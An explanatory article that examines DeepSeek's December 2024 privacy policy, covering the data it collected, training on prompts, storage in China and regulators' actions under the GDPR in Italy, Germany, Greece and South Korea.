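# DeepSeek's January 2025 privacy policy: data collected, storage in China and sharing

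## The policy and the service it covered

In its English-language privacy policy of 5 December 2024, the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek told users of its chatbot what data it collected about them, where it stored the data and who might receive it. The policy was in force on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and millions of people outside China began trying the chatbot. DeepSeek replaced the policy on 14 February. By then, data protection authorities in Italy, Ireland, Greece and several other countries had started questioning the company.

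Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in May 2023, according to *DeepSeek*, a fact sheet from the US Army's Special Operations Command (USASOC). The company builds large language models, which generate text by predicting the words most likely to come next. It offers them to the public through a website and a free app, and to software developers through a separate platform. One of these models, R1, is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators reacted, DeepSeek claimed to match OpenAI's o1 model at a fraction of the cost. Within days of R1's release, the DeepSeek app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value.

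Accounts of the launch give different dates. Christakis and Raj date the release of R1 to 27 January, the day of the market fall. The Italian legal news service QuotidianoPiù (2025), writing on 29 January, dated DeepSeek's announcement to 20 January, though it named R1-Zero, a sibling model. The earlier date is the better one, since investors were reacting to a model already in circulation. The app's launch date is less certain. Poland's data protection authority (UODO), in *The Personal Data Protection Office recommends caution when using DeepSeek* (2025), said that the chatbot entered the world market in January 2025 and was downloaded 3.6 million times in its first two weeks. UODO published that figure on 7 February, so the app must have launched by 24 January, but these accounts don't establish the exact day.

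DeepSeek dated the policy more than six weeks before R1 came out, and the company already had terms in place for its developer platform in May 2024. The rush of users who arrived in late January were therefore using R1 under a policy that predated it.

### What a privacy policy does in law

Much of the argument over the policy concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An email address is personal data, and so is a chatbot prompt (the text, audio or file that a user submits) if it describes an identifiable person. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, as a hosting company does when it stores a client's files.

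Under Articles 12 to 14, the controller must tell people, in clear language, who it is, what it does with their data and on what legal ground, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. Controllers usually do this in a privacy policy. Publishing one does not make the processing lawful, because the controller still needs a valid legal ground for each thing it does. The policy also does not reach everyone whose data end up in the system. For example, a colleague whose medical history somebody pastes into a prompt has probably never seen it. *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, published by the Lithuanian authority VDAI, urged users to think carefully before entering their own or other people's data.

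DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, but the GDPR can still apply to it under Article 3(2), which covers organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Consumer groups relied on this rule in Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025), a complaint of 28 January to Italy's data protection authority. The next day, DeepSeek told the authority that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its processing. The authority rejected this in an order, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), because people in Italy could still reach the chatbot through the website.

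In the same order, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, relied on DeepSeek's policy to establish where the data was stored, and checked the app stores and the website to find out whether Italians could still use the service. A policy is good evidence of what a company has admitted or reserved the right to do, but weak evidence of what its software does on a given day, since the company may collect less than the policy allows or run code that the policy does not mention. In one such case, reported by Fortune (2025) on 5 February, security researchers deciphered heavily obfuscated script on DeepSeek's web login page and found connections to infrastructure belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. They concluded that the code could send some login information there, which does not establish that any was sent. The policy alone could not have confirmed or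 ruled out this capability.

### Who the controllers were

DeepSeek's December 2024 policy named Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the two companies providing and controlling the service. That sentence of the policy is still available because Euroconsumers quoted it in full. The consumer groups concluded that the two were joint controllers, meaning companies that decide together why and how to process the data. LexisNexis' *DeepSeek AI* (2025), a legal news item of 29 January, also described two Chinese companies in joint control. The Garante directed its order to both companies as controllers and gave a single address for them, in Beijing's Haidian district.

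In its developer platform terms, dated 15 May 2024, DeepSeek (2024) had already described the platform as jointly owned and operated by the Beijing company, the Hangzhou company and their affiliates.

Two weeks after the Italian order, DeepSeek removed the Beijing company from its policy. In the version of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) named only Hangzhou DeepSeek as data controller, and it has done so since. DeepSeek gave no reason in the new text. It may have reorganised its operations or only revised the wording. The policy alone cannot show which, because under the GDPR a controller is whoever actually makes the decisions about the data. If staff of the Beijing company went on making them after 14 February, that company remained a controller whatever the policy stated. It is clearer who the controllers were in January 2025, because DeepSeek's policy and the regulator's order both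 name the two companies.

### Services inside and outside the policy

The Garante described the DeepSeek service as running through an app, a website, software and related services, and Euroconsumers' complaint covered much the same range. The December policy therefore applied to people who used the chat page in a browser as well as those who had installed the app.

The policy very probably covered developers' accounts too. DeepSeek's developer platform sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send prompts and receive answers. USASOC's summary of the policy lists payment orders and transactions among the data collected. The chatbot was free, so these entries probably refer to customers paying for the API.

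In the February 2025 version, DeepSeek stated that the policy does not cover the data of people who use an app another company has built on the API, and that the developer, as controller, should give them its own notice. If a customer types a passport number into a travel agency's enquiry assistant built this way, the number goes to DeepSeek's model as part of the prompt, but according to DeepSeek the customer should look to the agency's policy for an explanation. If DeepSeek used the agency's prompts for its own purposes, however, it would be a controller for that use regardless of the disclaimer. The passages that readers quoted from the December 2024 policy do not include this exclusion, so it is uncertain whether users of such apps had been told about it in January.

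The policy also does not apply to someone who runs R1 without using DeepSeek's services. The company published the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that determine its answers, under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone with sufficient hardware can download them and run the model locally. In an article for a privacy professionals' association, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis explains that prompts then stay on the organisation's own servers and nothing passes to DeepSeek's infrastructure in China (Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*). Some of the experts who spoke to the trade publication Digiday also thought R1 could be secure enough for business use in an environment that the client controls.

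Local use has its own risks, though they have little to do with a privacy policy. Christakis cites the security firm HiddenLayer, which noted that the official configuration requires a setting that lets the downloaded package execute arbitrary Python code. Another firm, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official weights but found unsafe modified copies in circulation. Whether prompts stay on a user's computer therefore depends on which files the user downloads and what those files can run.

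The name "DeepSeek" is used for all of these arrangements, and warnings about the policy in early 2025 did not always distinguish between them. For instance, the clause on "keystroke patterns or rhythms" applied to people using DeepSeek's own services, not to a hospital or bank running the weights on its own machines.

### Versions and the surviving text

DeepSeek has revised the policy at least three times. The newest known version carries the date 10 February 2026.

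| Date of version | Where its wording survives |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Quotations and summaries, mostly from January and February 2025 |
| 14 February 2025 | DeepSeek's text, without its bulleted lists |
| 22 December 2025 | Quotations in Christakis |
| 10 February 2026 | DeepSeek (2026), without its bulleted lists |

The Garante dated the first version 5 December 2025. This must be a mistake for 2024, since the order dates from January 2025.

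Stored copies of the two DeepSeek texts keep the headings and running prose but lack the bulleted lists under headings such as "Information You Provide", where DeepSeek listed the specific kinds of data. A type of data missing from these copies may still have appeared in the policy that users saw.

Without a complete archived copy, the evidence for the December 2024 version is what people wrote about it while it was in force. The best evidence is direct quotation, such as the controller sentence in the Euroconsumers complaint and the short phrases in the LexisNexis item. USASOC's fact sheet is the fullest summary and covers the policy category by category. It is undated, but it links to the policy at its original address on DeepSeek's chat site, and the latest date visible in its other links is 1 February 2025, so it almost certainly describes the December text. VDAI's Lithuanian notice also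 predates DeepSeek's 14 February change to the policy, because it refers to a European meeting on 11 February as upcoming.

Paraphrases of the policy need more caution. LexisNexis told its readers that DeepSeek retains data "indefinitely", but the policy wording it quoted was "for as long as necessary", which is vague but does not mean the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* listed "keystrokes" among the data collected, while USASOC listed "keystroke patterns". "Keystrokes" suggests that DeepSeek logged every key pressed, but "keystroke patterns" may refer only to the timing of a person's typing.

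Euroconsumers, LexisNexis and the Garante all read DeepSeek's December policy in the last days of January 2025 and reported that it disclosed storage in China. Christakis, writing a year afterwards, states that the policy did not disclose where DeepSeek stored data, but Christakis and Raj describe it as candid on this point in their longer study. The January reports are more reliable because they were made at the time. For the same reason, wording from February 2025 or later does not show what the December policy contained unless someone recorded the same words before 14 February.

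Since the February 2025 revision, DeepSeek has put its terms for European users in a supplement at the end of its general policy, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reported at the time. The supplement applies to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it was still there in February 2026. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a separate policy for the EU.

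DeepSeek now has a second set of documents for the United Kingdom, under the name "DSeek". Hangzhou DeepSeek applied to register that name as a British trade mark for chatbot software on 25 November 2025, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/049* (2025), so the name is the company's own. DeepSeek's *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026), dated 27 March, names the Hangzhou company as owner and operator and refers users to a "DSeek Privacy Policy" for the handling of personal information. DeepSeek's *DSeek Cookies Policy* (2026), dated 16 July, lists cookies on DeepSeek's existing chat and developer sites, which suggests that DSeek is the same service under a new name. The DSeek terms and policies came more than a year after the R1 release, so nobody who signed up in January 2025 did so under them.

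## What DeepSeek said it collected, used and kept

DeepSeek's December 2024 policy sorted the data it collected into three groups: data that users provide, data it collects automatically, and data it receives from other companies. Someone who types a question and reads the answer doesn't see most of this collection. As a hypothetical example, Marta, a student in Porto, tries the chatbot on her laptop in the last week of January 2025. Her first session shows when DeepSeek could collect each kind of data, if it collected everything the policy allowed.

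### One user's first session

Marta's browser has to send her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, so that the chat page can reach her. DeepSeek said it also collected her device model, operating system and system language. According to Digiday, the policy also covered cookies, web beacons and pixel tags. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. Beacons and pixel tags are usually invisible images that let a company log when someone opens a page.

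Next she creates an account. USASOC's summary lists the profile details as date of birth, username, email, address, phone number and password. "Address" is probably a mistake for "email address", since a later version of the policy, quoted in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, mentions no postal address. If Marta signs in through Google or Apple instead, DeepSeek may collect information from that company. Either way, DeepSeek assigns her a user ID and her laptop a device ID. When she installs the app on her phone, DeepSeek can use these IDs to connect what she does on the two devices.

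DeepSeek's category of user input included "text or audio input, prompt, uploaded files, feedback, chat history, or other content", as quoted by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software. If a tenant uploads her tenancy agreement to ask whether her landlord may keep her deposit, DeepSeek also receives the landlord's details from the agreement. Because the category includes chat history, DeepSeek can store her question with one about her health under the same user ID. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or immigration status.

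DeepSeek also records which features users use and what they do in the service, and it may collect crash reports. If they pay for API access, it keeps records of their orders and transactions. If they contact the company, it may collect proof of their identity or age, which Tom's Hardware took to mean documents such as a driving licence.

Device fingerprinting means identifying a device from a combination of technical details like these, even when none of them could identify it alone. Andrew Hoog, founder of the mobile security firm NowSecure, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) on 6 February that DeepSeek's iPhone app collected a lot of data about the user's device and was "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting". NowSecure had taken the app apart, so his remark concerns the software as well as the policy.

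According to USASOC's summary, DeepSeek also receives data from advertising and measurement partners about people's activity on other websites, in other apps and in shops, including purchases. These partners may send mobile identifiers, phone numbers, cookie identifiers and hashed email addresses. Hashing turns an address into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse, but it gives little protection from a company that already has the address. Suppose Marta buys running shoes online with the email address she gave DeepSeek. The shop's advertising partner hashes the address and sends the result to DeepSeek along with the purchase. DeepSeek can hash its own users' addresses the same way, find the matching string and attach the purchase to Marta's account.

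### The keystroke clause

DeepSeek wrote that it collected "device model, operating system, keystroke patterns or rhythms, IP address, and system language". The reference to keystrokes drew the most attention. DeepSeek put it among the technical details of the device and listed the text of prompts separately, under user input. This suggests that the clause concerned how a person types, and Security Magazine also read it as a form of behavioural biometrics.

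Typing biometrics, also called keystroke dynamics, usually measures how long a person holds each key down and the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. In this invented example, Marta and her flatmate each type the word "the", and somebody then types it again on Marta's account. All times are in milliseconds.

| Typist | Hold T | Gap T to H | Hold H | Gap H to E | Hold E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
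| Marta | 95 | 60 | 80 | 45 | 105 |
| Flatmate | 130 | 140 | 115 | 20 | 90 |
| Unknown | 98 | 55 | 84 | 50 | 101 |

A simple program adds up the differences between the unknown sample and each stored one. The total is 21 milliseconds for Marta and 189 for her flatmate, so the program attributes the unknown sample to Marta. Real systems use more text and allow for variation in how a person types the same word.

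Methods that identify people by their typing also make mistakes. In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (2009), Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion had 51 people type the same ten-character password 400 times each, then tested 14 detection methods on the timings. The best method, a refined version of the sum above, wrongly rejected the real user 9.6% of the time when set to wrongly accept impostors equally often. That is too unreliable to replace a password, but it could help a company notice that somebody else may be using an account.

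Keylogging is different because it records the keys themselves. If Marta types "I was sacked", deletes it, and sends "I lost my job" instead, DeepSeek receives the second sentence because she submitted it, while a keylogger would capture both. A record of timings alone would contain neither, but some systems also store which key each timing belongs to, and DeepSeek did not specify what it meant to store. Timings can also reveal some of the content. The Asia Business Daily pointed out that typing patterns could help someone infer a password.

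Some of the coverage treated these as the same thing. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* discussed the keystroke clause under the heading "Keystroke logging". ExpressVPN told readers that DeepSeek logs everything they type, but cited the passage on user input, which covers content that people provide to the service. The keystroke clause is not evidence that DeepSeek captured deleted drafts or typing in other programs.

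Under the GDPR, data about behaviour, such as typing patterns, can count as biometric data if technical processing makes it possible to identify a person from it. A company that uses biometric data to identify people needs both an ordinary legal ground and an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent. According to Christakis and Raj, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) objected that DeepSeek had not explained why it needed the typing data or how it would protect it.

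DeepSeek removed the item in its 14 February 2025 revision. Its explanation became public on 24 April, when the PIPC announced the results of its preliminary inspection. DeepSeek told the commission that it had drafted the clause before deciding what data to collect, and that it had not collected any such data. The denial covered users in every country, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

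An earlier statement by South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) is hard to reconcile with this. On 9 February the agency said it had confirmed that DeepSeek included a function to collect keyboard input patterns that can identify individuals, according to a Reuters story in Interaksyon, *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025). The agency attributed its findings to a "technical verification", but The Asia Business Daily's report on the announcement, *NIS*, does not describe the method. Several of the agency's other points, such as the lack of a fixed retention period, could have come from DeepSeek's published terms, and the point about typing may have as well.

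The accounts of the PIPC's inspection present the denial as DeepSeek's own statement and do not mention a test of it. An examiner could test it by checking whether the page or app records the times of key presses, and then looking for those times in the data it sends out. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, because companies do draft policies more broadly than they need to, but it remains unproven without a published result from such a test in early 2025.

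### Prompts as training data

DeepSeek used what people typed both to answer them and to develop its models. Citing the policy, Xataka On's *DeepSeek Is the Hot New AI Model* reported that the company trained its models on collected data and monitored interactions, though it was unclear whether staff read conversations. The PIPC confirmed that DeepSeek used the data for training but found that the company had not explained this well enough in its terms or its policy.

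A developer can train a model on a conversation by having it predict the text word by word and adjusting its weights to make the actual words more likely. If Marta marks an answer as bad, the developer can also train the model to favour other answers. Her deposit question will probably leave no recognisable trace among billions of other sentences, but models sometimes memorise unusual or repeated text. Deleting the chat does not undo training that has already happened. In the February version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025), DeepSeek offered to consider requests to correct or remove inaccurate personal information in the chatbot's answers, but only as far as the law and "the technical capabilities of our models" allowed.

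In the February version, DeepSeek also told European users that it used their input, their messages to the company, device and network information, and logs to improve its services and train its models. It relied mainly on legitimate interests as its legal ground, which under the GDPR allows a company to process data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. By February 2026 DeepSeek had added account data, location data and cookies to the list. The entry covers several purposes, including analysis of how people use the service, so it does not establish that DeepSeek trains models on account details.

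DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it trains on chats. It described the training data of V3-Base, the model underlying R1, as web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing which of its products supply data for training, or for notifying those products' users.

The PIPC found that at launch DeepSeek, unlike its competitors, gave users no way to opt out of having their data used for training. The NIS had made the same criticism on 9 February. According to The Asia Business Daily, DeepSeek's revised policy of 14 February did not add an opt-out. The revision did give an email address for people who refused to let DeepSeek process their data as described, but DeepSeek did not promise in that sentence to act on their messages.

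DeepSeek introduced an opt-out on 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) attributes the change to the PIPC's intervention. Users can now have their input deleted and keep it out of AI training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. By then, DeepSeek could already have trained on anything Marta typed in January, and deleting the stored copy would not change a model already trained on it.

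### How long DeepSeek kept the data

The December policy set no fixed retention period. USASOC quotes DeepSeek as saying it kept information "for as long as necessary to provide our Services" and for the policy's other purposes. The company also kept data to meet legal and contractual obligations, to deal with legal claims, and where it had a legitimate business interest, such as improving its services, which has no obvious end.

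In the February 2025 version, DeepSeek said it keeps account information, input and payment information for as long as the user has an account, and may keep data longer if the user breaks its rules. So if Marta stops using DeepSeek after a week but never closes her account, the company can keep her tenancy agreement for years. DeepSeek still had this rule in 2026. The surviving quotations from the December text do not include it, so Marta may not have been able to read it when she signed up.

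According to the February version, users could delete their chat history in the settings. They could also delete their whole account, but could not then reactivate it or retrieve its contents. DeepSeek did not specify how soon it would erase its own copies or whether this included backups. It promised only that it and its service providers would destroy or anonymise the data once DeepSeek no longer needed them. The PIPC had criticised the policy in force at the Korean launch for omitting the procedure and timetable for destroying data.

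### Children

DeepSeek told the PIPC that it did not collect personal information from children under 14. The commission found that the company did not check users' ages at registration, Radio Free Asia reported, so DeepSeek had no reliable way of knowing whether a user was under 14. The December policy listed date of birth among the profile details, but a child could enter a false one.

In the February 2025 version, DeepSeek wrote that it did not "actively collect" data from under-14s and would try to delete any it found it had collected without a guardian's consent. Users aged 14 to 17 were to read and accept the policy with a parent or guardian. DeepSeek added age verification during the Korean inspection, and the PIPC advised it to delete the data it had collected from minors. By February 2026 the company had dropped the age of 14 from its general clause, which now refers only to "children".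 The European supplement still has a legal ground for users between 14 and 18, so 14 appears to remain the minimum age there.

### Comparison with US chatbots

Anthropic, the US company that makes the chatbot Claude, put a new policy into effect twelve days after the date on DeepSeek's. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, covers many of the same kinds of data: contact details, payment information, prompts, device type, operating system, IP address, cookies and logs. It is broader in some places, although these are not the main differences between the two policies. Anthropic listed browsing history and "probabilistic identifiers", which link a device to a person by likelihood, and it stored the entire conversation if a user rated an answer.

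| | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Typing patterns | Listed until 14 February 2025 | Not listed |
| Users' activity elsewhere, from advertising partners | Listed | Not listed as a source |
| Training on chats | Yes, with no opt-out until 17 March 2025 | Not by default |
| Retention | "as long as necessary" | "as long as reasonably necessary" |
| Deleted chats | No deadline given | Erased from Anthropic's systems within 30 days |
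| Age limit | 14 | 18 |

For an ordinary user, the most important difference concerned training. Anthropic said it would "not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models, unless" the conversation was flagged for safety review, the user had reported the material or sent it as feedback, or the user had opted in. Marta's deposit question would normally have stayed out of Claude's training data without her doing anything.

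DeepSeek and Anthropic were much closer on retention. In February 2025, DeepSeek promised to destroy or anonymise data it no longer needed, and its wording matches Anthropic's exactly. Such vague retention rules are common among chatbot companies. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), a comparison of platform policies, found that platforms generally keep data as needed, although some, such as Google's Gemini, keep certain data for 24 to 36 months by default.

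In May 2026, for *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues opened accounts on 25 general-purpose chatbot websites, asked about the weather and a dentist, and captured the outgoing traffic. They looked for the titles that chatbots generate for each conversation, which often reveal its subject. Thirteen sites sent titles to outside tracking companies. DeepSeek's site sent both the title and the user's email address to a tracker belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with an identifier that could link the two. ChatGPT's site sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, while Grok's sent titles to Google but no email address. The researchers also tested Claude, which was not among the thirteen. They visited the websites from the United States sixteen months after R1's release, so their results cannot show what DeepSeek's site or app collected in January 2025.

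## Storage in China

DeepSeek told users in its December 2024 policy, under "Where We Store Your Information", that it kept their information "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". BGR's *DeepSeek AI collects tons of data about you* (2025) quoted the passage on 28 January. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) cited the same section when it warned businesses that all personal data went to servers in China.

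Christakis is mistaken in saying that the December version did not give the storage location, because BGR published its quotation more than two weeks before DeepSeek first revised the text. Christakis may have been thinking of the separate storage clause for European users, which DeepSeek added only on 14 February.

DeepSeek said it stored data in China but did not name a city, say whether it owned or rented the servers, or rule out copies elsewhere. It also did not define "secure". Tom's Guide found no mention of encryption in the policy, and South Korea's PIPC objected that DeepSeek had not described its safety measures, according to Christakis and Raj. In the February 2025 version, DeepSeek promised "commercially reasonable" security and warned that no internet transmission is fully secure. Article 32 of the GDPR instead requires security appropriate to the risk.

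DeepSeek also promised that transfers of data abroad would be "in accordance with the requirements of applicable data protection laws", as LexisNexis quoted it on 29 January, but did not name those laws. The better-known promise of "appropriate safeguards" seems to have come later, since The Asia Business Daily reported it as an addition of 14 February. The February sentence begins "Where required, we will use appropriate safeguards" and continues, after only a comma, with "we will do so in accordance with" the law, which suggests that DeepSeek added a new opening to an existing sentence.

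"Appropriate safeguards" is a term from Article 46 of the GDPR. It covers measures such as standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the European Commission that commit the company receiving the data to protecting it. DeepSeek did not specify which safeguards it would use or for which countries. It also promised safeguards only "where required" by law, and lawyers disagree about whether they are required when a user types a prompt directly into DeepSeek's website.

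### The exposed database

In January 2025, while DeepSeek was promising secure servers, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet. According to Christakis, it contained more than a million lines of chat histories and API secrets. An API secret works like a password for software, so anyone who copies one may be able to use a service as if they were the secret's owner. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, and DeepSeek closed the database to outsiders.

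One conversation can fill many lines, so a million lines could come from fewer than a million users. The finding also does not show that anyone other than Wiz's researchers copied the data. But if Marta's question about her deposit was in the database, a stranger could have read it without breaking into anything.

The PIPC also found security weaknesses. Christakis and Raj report that these included problems with access controls around the systems on which programmers build and test software, and that DeepSeek fixed them during the Korean inspection. It is unclear whether they were related to the database that Wiz found.

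The word "secure" was therefore wrong for at least one database of users' chats. The fault had little to do with China, since a database left open in Europe would have exposed the same conversations. Closing the database did not address the separate concern that Chinese authorities might demand the data.

### Italy's order

After the consumer groups' complaint, Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and from where, why and on what legal grounds it used them, and where it stored them. The lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio writes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied the day after the request, denying that the GDPR applied to it, and the Garante issued its order on 30 January.

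In a few lines, the Garante rejected DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR did not apply to it, relying on Article 3(2)(a), which covers companies abroad that serve people in the EU. Under the GDPR's recitals, the rule does not cover a company merely because people in the EU can open its website. But the Garante also had evidence that Italians who had already registered could still use the chatbot, and DeepSeek's statement that it had removed the app from the Italian stores implied that the app had been there. Two weeks later, DeepSeek published terms for European users with a table of GDPR legal grounds, which is hard to reconcile with its claim. According to Christakis, every data protection authority that considered the claim rejected it.

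The Garante found breaches of several parts of the GDPR:

| Provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 to 14 | Clear information for users | The policy was incomplete and available only in English |
| Article 6 | A legal ground for each use of data | DeepSeek did not specify the grounds for each use |
| Chapter III | Rights such as access and deletion | The lack of information affected people's use of these rights |
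| Article 27 | A representative in the EU | DeepSeek had not appointed one |
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the regulator | DeepSeek's reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Article 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | DeepSeek stored the data in China |

The first finding is the easiest to check, because anyone could see that the policy was in English and what information it lacked. The finding on legal grounds is less direct, because a company may have a valid ground and fail to state it in its policy. But the GDPR also requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, and DeepSeek had not explained its grounds when the Garante asked.

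The Garante's security finding has the least support. The Garante cited the policy's statement that DeepSeek stored data in China and concluded that this violated the GDPR's safeguards, "in particular Article 32". It did not identify a weak server or missing protection, or explain why storage in China was in itself insecure. The database that Wiz found would have been better evidence, but the Garante did not mention it.

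The order took effect when DeepSeek received it and prohibited the company from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante called the restriction "definitive", although it had not finished investigating and reserved the right to decide on further measures. D'Ottavio reads this as a ban on collecting, processing or storing Italian users' data until DeepSeek resolves the problems. Disobeying the order could lead to criminal penalties under Italian law and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

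The order was still in force on 29 January 2026, when Christakis and Raj published their study. It is unclear whether the Garante has changed it since. The Garante also blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, but lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and gave users a way to keep their data out of training.

By January 2026, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had closed a separate investigation into whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek gave binding commitments in return, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). The settlement did not lift the Garante's order, which concerned personal data.

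### The EU representative

Article 27 requires most companies that serve people in the EU from abroad to appoint a representative there, whom users and regulators can contact. DeepSeek had not appointed one, so EU users who wanted their data deleted could only email the company in China. Luxembourg's data protection authority warned on 3 February 2025 that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights.

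Greece's data protection authority opened an investigation on 6 February and issued an interim ruling on 21 May. A week later, DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a company in Vienna, as its EU representative. The authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Christakis and Raj describe the appointment as almost five months after the Italian ban, but it was just under four.

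*DeepSeek and personal data transfers to China*, an early 2025 analysis by the law firm Shoosmiths, suggested that DeepSeek had a reason to hesitate before appointing a representative, because doing so could give campaigners a target. The privacy group NOYB had just filed complaints about transfers to China by companies including TikTok and Shein.

A representative is only a contact point and does not count as an establishment in the EU. DeepSeek therefore still lacked the single lead regulator that a company with a European headquarters would have, and each national authority could still pursue it separately. In the February 2026 version of the policy, DeepSeek names Prighter as its representative for both the EU and the United Kingdom.

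### Berlin's action

Berlin's data protection commissioner took a different legal route from Italy's regulator. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data outside the EU. DeepSeek did not comply.

According to Christakis and Raj, the commissioner announced on 27 June that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to "Chinese data processors". The commissioner relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, which restricts transfers to countries outside the EU. Companies can transfer data freely to a country if the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. China has no such decision, so DeepSeek needed appropriate safeguards under Article 46. The commissioner said DeepSeek had given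 no "convincing evidence" that users' data had essentially equivalent protection in China. The commissioner also objected that Chinese authorities had extensive access rights and that users lacked effective remedies against them.

The same day, the Berlin commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. The platform must consider the notice but does not have to agree. The commissioner coordinated the report with three other German data protection authorities. Apple and Google declined to remove the app, and it was still available in Germany in January 2026.

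Christakis and Raj object to this use of the Digital Services Act because it asks two companies to judge a complicated GDPR dispute. Conflicting notices from regulators in different countries could also leave the app available in one EU member state and blocked in another.

### Is typing a prompt a transfer?

Christakis argues that Berlin chose the wrong part of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has a three-part test in its Guidelines 05/2021. Data movement counts as a transfer under Chapter V only if it meets all three conditions:

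1. The GDPR applies to a controller or processor, known as the exporter, for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data, or makes them available, to another controller or processor, known as the importer.
3. The importer is in a country outside the EU.

If a user in Berlin asks DeepSeek to write a letter contesting a parking fine and types in his name and address, his prompt goes to a server in China.

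On the commissioner's reading, Jonas's data have left the EU for China, which has no adequacy decision. DeepSeek must therefore have safeguards under Article 46 of the GDPR. Since it has not demonstrated any, the data flow is unlawful.

On Christakis's reading, DeepSeek is the importer, but there is no exporter, so the second condition is not met. Jonas is a private person writing about his own affairs, not a controller or processor, and no company in Europe handles the prompt before DeepSeek receives it. Example 1 in the EDPB's guidelines covers the same situation, in which a company outside the EU targets people there and collects their data directly. The EDPB concludes that Chapter V "does not apply". In early 2025, Shoosmiths reached the same conclusion about private users.

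The rest of the GDPR still protects Jonas. DeepSeek must have a legal ground for using his prompt, tell him what it does with the prompt, protect it and have a representative in the EU. For this reason, Christakis and Raj consider the Garante's reference to Article 32 more precise than Berlin's reliance on Chapter V.

If DeepSeek passes Jonas's letter to a separate Chinese company that checks prompts for abuse, DeepSeek is a controller subject to the GDPR and is sending the data to a processor outside the EU. This meets all three conditions, even though the letter was already in China. DeepSeek would need safeguards on either reading. It could sign standard contractual clauses with the other company, but it would also have to assess whether Chinese law would prevent that company from complying with them. Christakis notes that DeepSeek has not said it plans to do this assessment. Shoosmiths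 agrees that transfer rules apply to onward sharing but expects them to be hard to enforce.

The answer also changes if Jonas uses DeepSeek at work. If he runs a physiotherapy practice and pastes in a patient's notes, the practice is a controller in Germany and becomes the exporter, so it is responsible for having safeguards in place before the notes go to China. An employee who does this without asking could put their employer in the same position.

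Berlin's argument fits poorly with the EDPB's test when data is collected directly from users. Standard contractual clauses also need a company on each side, and Jonas has no company to sign them. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the courts, but departing from them is awkward for a German regulator because German regulators sit on the board that issued them.

The commissioner's phrase "Chinese data processors" is an odd description of DeepSeek, which is a controller. If the commissioner meant other companies that handle data for DeepSeek, Chapter V applies to those flows, and the objection about direct collection does not answer the complaint. If the phrase was only a loose name for DeepSeek, Christakis has the better argument.

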